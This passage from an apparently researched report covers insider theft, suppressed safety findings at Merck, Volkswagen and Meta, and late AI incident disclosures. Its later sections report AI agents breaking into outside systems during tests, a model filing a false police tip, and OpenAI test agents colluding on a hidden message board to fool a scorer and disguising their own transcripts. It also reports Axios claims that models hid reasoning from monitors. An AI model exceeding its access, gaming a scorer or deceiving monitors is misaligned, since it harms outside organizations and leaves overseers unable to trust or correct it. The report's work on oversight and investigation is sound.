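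The prosecution had evidence of a connection to the Chinese state. In November 2023 Ding circulated a presentation that cited China's national AI policies. In December he prepared an application to a government talent program in Shanghai, saying his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. An internal Zhisuan memo from the same month described plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

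But all of this came from the last months of 2023, and the uploads had ended that spring. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said he found it "very hard" to conclude from Ding's actions in September or October that Ding had the same intent in April. Prosecutors argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022. They also argued that his download of the files in December 2023 was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April, and that the government had never asked the jury to treat the December download as a theft.

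On 29 June the judge refused to order a new trial. He wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he took the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts but let the seven theft convictions stand. He found that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it.

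Acquittals of this kind are unusual because the judge must find that no rational jury could have convicted on the evidence. Chhabria called the case a "rare criminal trial", according to Miller (2026) in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, conclude that timing and even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent, and both seem to have helped Ding. The judge was presumably referring to the ineptitude when he used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which appear in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

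Ding's case shows why researchers who study insiders' motives need to date their evidence. People's aims change, and a plan that someone forms after a theft can't explain it. In January 2026, a researcher coding the case for a database of insiders would have read a Justice Department announcement about theft for the benefit of China, and might well have recorded divided loyalties as his motive. The researcher would now probably record ambition and money instead.

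Ambition fits the facts best. A prosecutor told the jury that Ding "wanted more in his career than what he had", and Ding told FBI agents that he had taken the confidential notes only for his career. The jury never heard that interview, because the agents had not read him his rights. His lawyers said that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anyone. So he may have wanted the files as insurance for a job he wasn't sure he could do, though that is a guess.

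The acquittal is limited evidence of his motive. Chhabria decided that the government had not proved a motive beyond a reasonable doubt, but a company needs much less proof to suspend someone's access, and it doesn't need to know the motive at all. Google could have acted on the uploads, the false statement about deleted files and the hidden second job without forming any view about China.

In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If he was right, the case shows how charging decisions distort the record of who steals secrets.

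### The sentence, the sanctions and the appeal

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports $25,000. One of these figures is probably a typo. The prison term and either fine are far below the maximum for each theft count, which is ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

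Hess (2026) reported that in October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. By then Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Two leaks of model weights

Ding took documents but not model weights. Weights have leaked from two other companies, in both cases after the company had deliberately shared them with outsiders.

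In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial license. About a week later someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, defended its decision to share the model with researchers, and asked websites to remove copies. Nobody has publicly established who leaked the weights or why. The leaker may have been an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one.

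The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on social media that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an old model. He added that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a leaked file to its source but can't retrieve copies that others have made.

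These leaks are weak evidence about how someone might steal a secret and dangerous model, since both companies had already decided to let outsiders hold the weights. They are more relevant to who counts as an insider. Mistral could not interview, train or monitor its customer's employees as it could its own, and anyone who shares weights with another organization depends on that organization's controls. The damage also became permanent very quickly, because Meta could not recover files that strangers had already copied. Google, by contrast, could lock Ding's laptop and recover it from his house.

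### An intern at ByteDance and an engineer at xAI

Some insiders damage AI work without taking anything. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large language models, and that online claims of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

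ByteDance did not give a motive, and rumors of a dispute over computing resources remain unconfirmed. The case is one of sabotage, not suppression or diversion, but it is relevant to both. Training runs fail for many innocent reasons, and colleagues may spend a long time looking for a bug before they suspect a person. Deliberate sabotage of a safety test would be hard to detect for the same reason.

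In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in a case closer to Ding's. xAI alleged that Li, who had worked on its chatbot Grok, took confidential files in July, shortly after he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. The company said it discovered the copying in August through its security logs, and that Li admitted at a meeting with his lawyers present that he had taken files. A federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

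These are one party's allegations in a civil suit, and a temporary order does not decide whether they are true. If they are, xAI's monitoring worked within weeks, while Google's took a year and a half. The alleged timing, just before a departure, is also typical of the CERT files. When an employee announces a resignation would then be a good time to search their recent file transfers, and a company can do that for everyone who leaves without accusing anybody.

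### Whether anyone has stolen a model's weights

The International AI Safety Report reported no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Ding's conviction does not change that, because the secrets he stole did not include weights. Other recent cases mentioned by The Next Web concern hardware. Prosecutors in Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, and a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro faces charges over exports to China. The report's statement therefore still seems to hold, provided that "theft" excludes the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, which happened after the companies had shared the weights.

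This is not very reassuring. Google has some of the largest security logs in the world, yet it missed Ding's uploads for a year and a half and learned of his company because he had promoted it on stage. A thief who kept quiet might never have prompted a tip. A company that discovered a theft of weights might also prefer to keep it private, because of the same fear of bad publicity that keeps other insider cases out of court.

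| Case | Access | Motive | First warning | Means of discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Engineer whose job covered the documents | Own career and start-up, according to the judge | Upload of 66 files in December 2023 | Tip about a public pitch, then a search of old logs | 18 months to the first alert, 19 to full discovery |
| LLaMA, Meta | Unknown; Meta had shared the weights with approved researchers | Unknown | None public | Weights appeared on a message board | About a week after the announcement |
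| Mistral | Employee of a customer with early access | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral | None public | Users recognized the model | Days from posting to confirmation; date of copying unknown |
| Intern, ByteDance | Intern at the company | Not stated | None public | Not stated | Unknown |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | Engineer who worked on Grok | New job at a competitor | Stock sale and departure | Security logs | Weeks |

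## Suppressed safety findings in the drug and car industries

Case files on insiders contain almost nothing about people who withhold test results. Lawsuits and prosecutions in other industries provide some of the missing evidence, because they forced companies to hand over the kind of emails and internal analyses that AI companies keep private. Two of the fullest records concern the painkiller Vioxx and Volkswagen's diesel cars.

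The Vioxx files are open because Merck, the drug's maker, chose to fight patients' claims in court. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* (2008) puts the resulting documents at 20 million pages and notes that most drug scandals end in a settlement that reveals much less. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and, in the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, accepted as true a 30-page statement of what its employees had done. Neither record is neutral, because patients' lawyers paid several of the experts who have written about Vioxx, and Volkswagen's statement covers only what the company and the prosecutors agreed to include.

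### Three missing heart attacks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx in May 1999. Merck hoped the drug would relieve arthritis pain without the stomach bleeding that older painkillers can cause, and ran a trial called VIGOR to show this. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Serious stomach and gut problems were about half as common on Vioxx, but heart attacks were more than four times as common.

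The New England Journal of Medicine published the trial on 23 November 2000. The paper gave heart attacks only as percentages, 0.4% on Vioxx (17 patients) and 0.1% on naproxen (4 patients). It left out three more Vioxx patients who had heart attacks. Five years later, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), by three of the journal's editors, gave the numbers with and without those three patients.

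| Patients | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without the three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| All, with the three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| No medical need for aspirin, without the three | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| No medical need for aspirin, with the three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

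The trial did not let patients take aspirin, though a few had heart conditions for which doctors would normally prescribe it. The paper concluded that the risk differed between those few and the other patients. All three missing heart attacks were among the other patients, so leaving them out made Vioxx look safer for that group. Even with the three included, the group's confidence interval contains 1 (no extra risk), so the numbers are too small to settle whether Vioxx raised these patients' risk.

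The paper's handling of the other 17 was arguably worse. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, points out that it gave the risk of stomach problems on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the risk of heart attacks on naproxen relative to Vioxx. Readers therefore saw a relative risk of 0.2, which sounds like a benefit of naproxen but also meant that Vioxx patients had about five times as many heart attacks. The paper suggested that naproxen protects the heart. Merck's scientists had looked for suitable studies showing so strong an effect and found none, according to Payne's 2008 opinion for a New Jersey appeals court in *John McDarby v. Merck & Co., Inc*. The opinion presents the facts as a jury could have found them against Merck and leaves out most of the company's defense.

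### The cut-off date

The journal's editors had known about the three extra heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA made them public, but assumed that the authors had learned of them too late to include them. In November 2005, a lawsuit revealed a Merck memo dated 5 July 2000. The memo indicated that at least two of the authors had known about all three heart attacks about four and a half months before publication, and before they submitted either of the paper's two revisions. The editors also worked out from a computer disk that someone had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before its first submission.

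Merck replied that the heart attacks came after a "pre-specified cut-off date", according to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ. Thomas Schnitzer, an author from outside Merck, defended the paper at more length in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). In his account, the independent safety-monitoring board had chosen the date, and the deleted table had been empty. The authors from outside Merck did not hear about the later heart attacks until six months after publication. He argued that researchers must not change a trial's rules afterwards, and that a fourfold risk and a fivefold risk are "essentially the same risk". The editors answered that authors must report even unexpected harms if they matter to patients.

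This date was preset only in a weak sense. Fixing a cut-off in advance is good practice because researchers who can choose when to stop counting can influence the result. In Payne's account, the safety board discussed an excess of deaths and heart problems on Vioxx in November and December 1999 and asked for a plan to analyze them. Alise Reicin, a Merck scientist who had largely drafted the trial's protocol, responded with a plan that stopped the heart count on 10 February 2000, while the stomach count continued until 9 March. (Schnitzer remembered a gap of about two weeks.) Whoever chose the date did so after the excess had begun to appear, and the board's request was itself a hint of which way the heart data were going.

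A cut-off also governs only the main analysis, so the authors could have added a sentence about the three later patients. Merck reported those patients to the FDA in October 2000 according to Payne, or in August according to CMAJ, in either case before the paper came out. Schnitzer has a point that the three patients barely change the estimate. The stronger complaint is that the paper gave little space to a fourfold risk its authors had already counted.

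Merck's lawyer Ted Mayer made a further argument in a letter responding to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), by Krumholz, Ross and colleagues. He wrote that Merck had presented the later data at a public FDA hearing in February 2001, and that the journal raised its concern only after lawyers sought its editors' testimony. His argument is a fair criticism of the journal, but it doesn't explain why doctors reading the paper in November 2000 had less information than the regulator.

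### Two ways to count deaths

Merck also tested Vioxx as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, and its reporting of those trials is a clearer example of suppression. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) compares what Merck calculated internally with what it told the FDA. Kronmal had obtained the internal files while working for a patient's lawyer.

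In April 2001 a Merck statistician pooled two of the trials and counted deaths among everyone assigned to each treatment, including people who had stopped taking it. There were 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo, about three times the risk. In July, Merck sent the FDA figures that mostly excluded deaths long after a patient had stopped treatment. These showed 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on the placebo, and Merck reported no specific increase in risk. Both methods have legitimate uses, but Merck did not give the FDA results from the April method until 2003.

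The FDA was still suspicious, and in December 2001 it asked whether the safety board for the ongoing trial knew about the excess deaths. Merck answered that the trial had no safety board, that Merck had not told the ethics committees at the individual sites about the deaths, and that the differences were probably due to chance. The trial continued for about two more years, during which 20 more patients died on Vioxx and 12 more on placebo. Psaty and Kronmal think a safety board would have stopped the trial early.

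In another trial, a 73-year-old woman taking Vioxx died after telling her son about chest pain. Eliav Barr, the Merck scientist responsible for classifying the death, thought a heart attack was the most likely cause but offered to call the cause unknown. According to Prospect, a more senior scientist preferred "unknown cause of death so that we don't raise concerns". Merck later said the concern was having to explain why it had not identified a heart attack immediately.

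### Who decided at Merck, and why

Edward Scolnick, the president of Merck's research division, knew about the heart risk almost immediately. On 9 March 2000 he wrote that the heart problems "are clearly there". A month later he wrote that he was "in minor agony" and wanted a 20,000-patient trial designed mainly to test safety. But when the FDA proposed a label in October 2001 that mentioned the risk, he told colleagues that Merck would not accept it. His emails suggest that someone can take a danger seriously in private and still resist telling customers about it.

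Merck's commercial motive is well documented. It was about to lose patents on six major drugs and was racing Pfizer, and Vioxx eventually earned more than $2.5 billion a year. Whether anyone knowingly put patients at risk remains disputed. Merck's board paid $21 million for an inquiry led by John Martin, a former federal judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* reports that Martin found "no basis" for claims that senior management had done so, though a lawyer who was not involved said a company's own counsel would be unlikely to conclude otherwise. The inquiry did criticize public statements that played down the risk, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*. In 2011 Merck pleaded guilty only to promoting Vioxx for an unapproved use. The Justice Department's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme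 to Pay Nearly One Billion* explains that Merck settled the allegations about misleading heart-safety statements as a civil matter, so the criminal case did not decide whether it had hidden the risk.

Merck had outside experts judge each suspected heart attack without knowing which drug the patient had taken, and VIGOR had a safety board that was meant to be independent. But two of the article's authors, who had both worked for the plaintiffs, wrote in reply to Mayer that the board's chair owned Merck stock and had signed a contract in March 2000, as the trial was ending, to advise Merck on drugs including Vioxx. Mayer did not deny the conflict in his letter, though he objected to the insinuation.

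The heart attacks missing from the paper appeared on the FDA's website 11 weeks after it was published, according to CMAJ's timeline, but evidence that some authors had known about them took five years to emerge. Reporting the findings to the FDA did not lead to a quick warning for patients. The Senate Finance Committee counted 22 months between the FDA's receipt of the VIGOR findings and a change to the label in April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found the same danger.

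More than 80 million people had taken the drug by then. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, a 2026 study, suggests there may have been 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That figure is very rough because it assumes that everyone who took the drug ran the same risk as patients in the last trial.

### Volkswagen's software

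In 2006 Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel car for the United States, where limits on nitrogen oxide pollution were about to become much stricter. Their supervisors realized they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy, so the engineers wrote software that recognized the government's emissions test. Regulators ran the test on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected this pattern, the car controlled its emissions fully. On the road it did not, and sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit.

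In May 2006 one engineer warned colleagues that an earlier version of the software, borrowed from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, existed purely to beat the test and could "absolutely not be used". That autumn other engineers objected to the head of engine development, whom the plea agreement calls Supervisor B. At a meeting in November he decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. His successor approved the project again in October 2007 after another contentious meeting.

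By 2012 parts were failing in customers' cars, and Volkswagen engineers suspected that the software was leaving some cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. In July they presented a document explaining this to two supervisors, one of whom was responsible for quality and product safety. Both supervisors told them to destroy the document. Volkswagen then improved the software so that it also checked whether the steering wheel was turning, and told customers that the update was for their benefit.

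Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap when they measured three vehicles' emissions on the road in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit. Two of the vehicles were Volkswagens with the software, and their emissions reached about 40 times the limit that applied in the test. Volkswagen employees learned of the results around March 2014. The California Air Resources Board, the state regulator, began asking increasingly specific questions and ran its own tests.

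Volkswagen supervisors decided to appear cooperative while hiding the software. For more than a year, their staff offered regulators false explanations and repairs that they knew did not address the cause. The regulators' threat not to approve the 2016 models was probably their most effective move. On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script for continuing the deception at the next day's meeting, but an employee ignored it and told the California officials that the cars treated emissions differently in tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, 17 months after the road study and almost nine years after Supervisor B's decision.

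Some employees responded by destroying evidence. Just before an order to preserve documents took effect, an in-house lawyer told engineers to "check" theirs, and several took this as advice to delete them. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. Concealment of a similar device in larger engines continued after the first admission. On 2 November, Volkswagen publicly denied that this device existed, and Audi admitted 17 days later that it did.

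The motive is clearer than at Merck. Selling diesels in America was a strategic goal, and the supervisors knew that an honest application would have kept the cars off the market. For the larger engines, the software also allowed a smaller tank of cleaning fluid, which made room for a bigger trunk. The company paid $4.3 billion in penalties, and prosecutors indicted six executives and employees, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The plea agreement defines "supervisors" as senior staff below the management board, so it doesn't establish what the board knew.

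### What carries over to AI testing

At both companies, people who saw the bad result told their superiors. A second reader inside the company would catch the silent evaluator in the invented example, but would have changed little at Volkswagen, where dozens of people knew and the head of engine development had heard the objections in person. The people who hid the findings were senior staff protecting an important product, not disgruntled employees or people about to leave. This supports the earlier guess that loyalty to a project is a motive for suppression. An AI company therefore needs a way for staff to report bad results to someone besides the managers responsible for the launch.

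AI companies also test their own products and choose what to count. In the Alzheimer's trials, as with the thirteen answers that a second reader reduced to nine, a defensible counting rule could hide a result without anyone writing down a false number. Kronmal could count the deaths again years later because Merck's raw data had survived. If an AI company keeps full transcripts of its tests, and not only the scores, a later investigator can check its results in the same way.

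Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect when a car was being tested, but an AI model may learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it. The road study suggests a partial remedy, which is to compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary work. Any difference would be harder to interpret than it was for cars, because Volkswagen's staff knew the reason for it and could eventually confess, while perhaps nobody at an AI company would know why its model behaves differently.

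The car regulators also had a legal limit and a standard test, so there was little to dispute when a car was 40 times over the limit. AI companies largely write their own danger thresholds, and experts can disagree about whether an answer counts as useful help with a weapon. But Volkswagen could cheat so precisely because the test never varied, which is a reason for AI evaluators to keep some of their questions secret.

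The largest difference is that outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if the company gives them access, while the West Virginia researchers needed three cars of kinds that anyone could buy. Once outsiders have access, repeating an AI test should be much easier than repeating VIGOR, which took more than a year and thousands of patients. Without access, they may find no trace of a hidden danger. Extra heart attacks kept appearing in later trials of Vioxx, but a model's ability to help build a weapon might not show until somebody used it for that.

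## Withheld or late disclosures at AI and social media companies

Lawsuits and prosecutions made internal documents from Merck and Volkswagen public. Much less is on the public record about AI companies, and it is mostly accusations by staff and admissions by the companies, so this section grades each case. "Proven" means that a court, a confession or records examined by outsiders have established what happened. "Alleged and denied" means that staff have made an accusation and the company disputes it. The third grade covers problems that a company disclosed itself, but late. None of the cases is a proven suppression of a dangerous finding, and the most detailed accusation concerns virtual reality headsets, not AI models.

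### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

On 8 September 2025, six whistleblowers publicly claimed that Meta had censored, blocked and required the deletion of research on harms to young people, according to *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025), from Senator Blackburn's office. The next day, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under oath before a US Senate subcommittee.

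The most serious claim concerns a study in Germany, where Meta had resumed selling its headsets in 2022. In Rev's transcript, *Meta Whistleblower Hearing*, Sattizahn says the study found that underage children using the headsets faced demands for sex acts and nude photos. He also says Meta demanded that the researchers erase the evidence and told him to design later studies to avoid collecting data on emotional and psychological harm.

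Savage, who led research on young users, testified that a Meta lawyer decided which studies she could do. She said she couldn't tell the senators what share of children came to harm because Meta hadn't let her find out. One project to measure users' ages had a budget of more than $1 million and the chief technology officer's approval, but Meta canceled it without explanation. Savage said that, to her knowledge, only Mark Zuckerberg could have overruled that officer, but this doesn't show that he did.

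Meta denies the allegations and called the hearing's central claims "nonsense", according to the news site MyJoyOnline. Its spokesperson Dani Lever said the whistleblowers had picked examples "to fit a predetermined and false narrative". She also said Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues related to its virtual reality division, including youth safety, according to TechYes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*. These approvals show that Meta did not ban research on such issues, but they don't settle the dispute, because much of the testimony is about what lawyers kept out of studies that went ahead.

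The allegations are therefore disputed, but they are stronger than most of their kind because the witnesses spoke under oath and the whistleblowers gave Congress internal documents. Still, the Senate hearing tested their claims less rigorously than a trial would have. No lawyer for Meta cross-examined the witnesses, and the subcommittee's chair, Marsha Blackburn, said at the outset that the company knew its products were unsafe and "just did not care". Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* (2025) also quotes this remark. The following week, she and other senators from both parties wrote to Meta, asking among other things how it reviews research proposals and how many of its users are under 13.

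Both witnesses gave the same motive. Meta judged its products by engagement, or how much people used them. Savage said that if Meta acknowledged its underage users, US children's privacy law would require it to remove them, and engagement would fall. If she is right, Meta had a financial incentive not to know which users were underage.

Savage mostly describes a company preventing bad results from being produced, whereas at Merck and Volkswagen someone hid a bad result that already existed. An AI company whose safety framework requires costly safeguards after a bad test has a similar reason to skip the test or run a weak version of it. A rule that staff must keep all their transcripts would not help in that case.

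The witnesses also said that the controls tightened after 2021, when Frances Haugen, another former employee, gave Congress internal research on teenagers' mental health. Savage recalled managers telling researchers that the censorship was meant to protect them from involvement in any future leak. Haugen's disclosure may have made later ones harder, because there was less on paper to disclose. Senator Grassley also alleged that Meta retaliated against Sattizahn by firing him six months after he warned his superiors that the company was breaking the privacy law. The timing is suspicious but doesn't by itself establish why Meta fired him.

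### Two incidents that Anthropic found late

Nobody accuses Anthropic of hiding either of the next two incidents, and both belong to the third grade.

In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the real internet. It found three in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but the tests had been set up wrongly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

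The incident had been in the company's own records for about seven months, and a search designed to find that kind of event had missed it. It came to light because an outsider was about to look at the files. This is some evidence that outside review is useful even when a company is honest, since preparing for a review can turn up things the reviewer might never have asked about.

In the second incident, Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its public models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule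 out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026).

Anthropic found the false tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic called them 81 days after the tip was sent. Nobody at the company noticed the tip for the first 72 days, which is a failure of monitoring. Only the last nine days could involve a choice to stay silent. That seems a short time in which to work out what had happened, although the police might reasonably expect a call on the day the tip was found.

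The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it briefed the White House, notified each government agency involved, and is changing its training to make such behavior less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

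Outsiders can check the claim of minimal impact in the Philadelphia case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police searched their own records and confirmed that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The other cases are harder to check, and readers have to take Anthropic's word for the harm, because the company withheld the organizations' names. It said openly that it was doing so and had legitimate reasons, partly the organizations' request and partly the risk of exposing weaknesses in their systems.

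### What METR could see at OpenAI

OpenAI had a far larger incident in the same month, when AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Both companies acknowledge the break-in, outside investigators have read the agents' transcripts, and California has since sued over it. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, but did so in stages, later acknowledging that its agents had also breached several other companies' services, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

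The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and some found they could leave messages for one another on a server that OpenAI was using to supply software.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their written reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers, and that they recognized the attack was outside their task.

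The three investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted and included the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the data.

The plan had been for two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators noted in their draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler, broader search. To test the new set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the new set were responsible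 for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

The check is worth copying because a company that hands over transcripts can leave out the worst ones, and a reader of the rest may never suspect it. Here, the transcripts and the board recorded the same events, so removing a transcript would have left messages on the board with no matching transcript. The safeguard isn't perfect, since OpenAI supplied both records, but someone hiding a transcript would have had to alter the two consistently.

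Much remained closed. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, nearly all of them about the agents: which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they concealed their actions. The investigators could not run the unreleased research model that made up about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI had deactivated it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The agreement also excluded several larger matters:

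- how the behavior arose in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes would
- the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems
- the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation.

The investigation produced good evidence about the agents but very little about the company. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May. The agreed scope did not cover when staff first noticed this, whom they told, or what those people did, which would be the central questions in any inquiry into suppression. The findings don't suggest that anyone at OpenAI hid the boards, but the investigation could not have established whether anyone did.

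OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues write that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in again, and they write that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

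A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have control over the text and access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants a full investigation to trace misbehavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Six days with generous access to data was a reasonable start, and apparently more than any law required OpenAI to offer, but OpenAI still chose the dates and made the final decision on what to publish.

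The investigators also had to ask whether the records were genuine. Agents had worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts to fool the scorer, and at least 96 transcripts (about 7%) contained actions that an agent had successfully disguised. All the disguised actions the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out better disguises, partly because nobody could read so much text in six days. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, although about 5% of the attackers had been copies of the same model, a conflict of interest that a company would normally avoid. In at least one case, its summary left out that an agent's behavior was plainly malicious, though this looks more like poor judgment than a cover-up.

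### Warnings from staff

In October 2026 David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic calling its culture "broken". Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) says he led the writing of the company's safety reports, so he was well placed to know whether they matched the tests behind them. According to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), he argues that the big AI companies are not careful enough, that safety controls keep failing, and that the industry needs standards like those for nuclear power plants. His criticism, as summarized there, is not about the accuracy of the reports.

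OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI had also recently delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety standard. Robinson's case is best graded as alleged and denied, though the allegation concerns the company's culture and not a particular hidden result.

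The Axios story of 24 November comes closer to describing an undisclosed finding. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They say both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Many employees doubt that the companies can ever release such models safely, and some told Axios they fear that executives will put profit first.

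The companies' replies don't contradict this. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company may slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. The story fits none of the three grades because it is alleged but not denied. Outsiders can't check it because the sources are unnamed, and "familiar with" could mean anything from running the tests to hearing about them in conversation.

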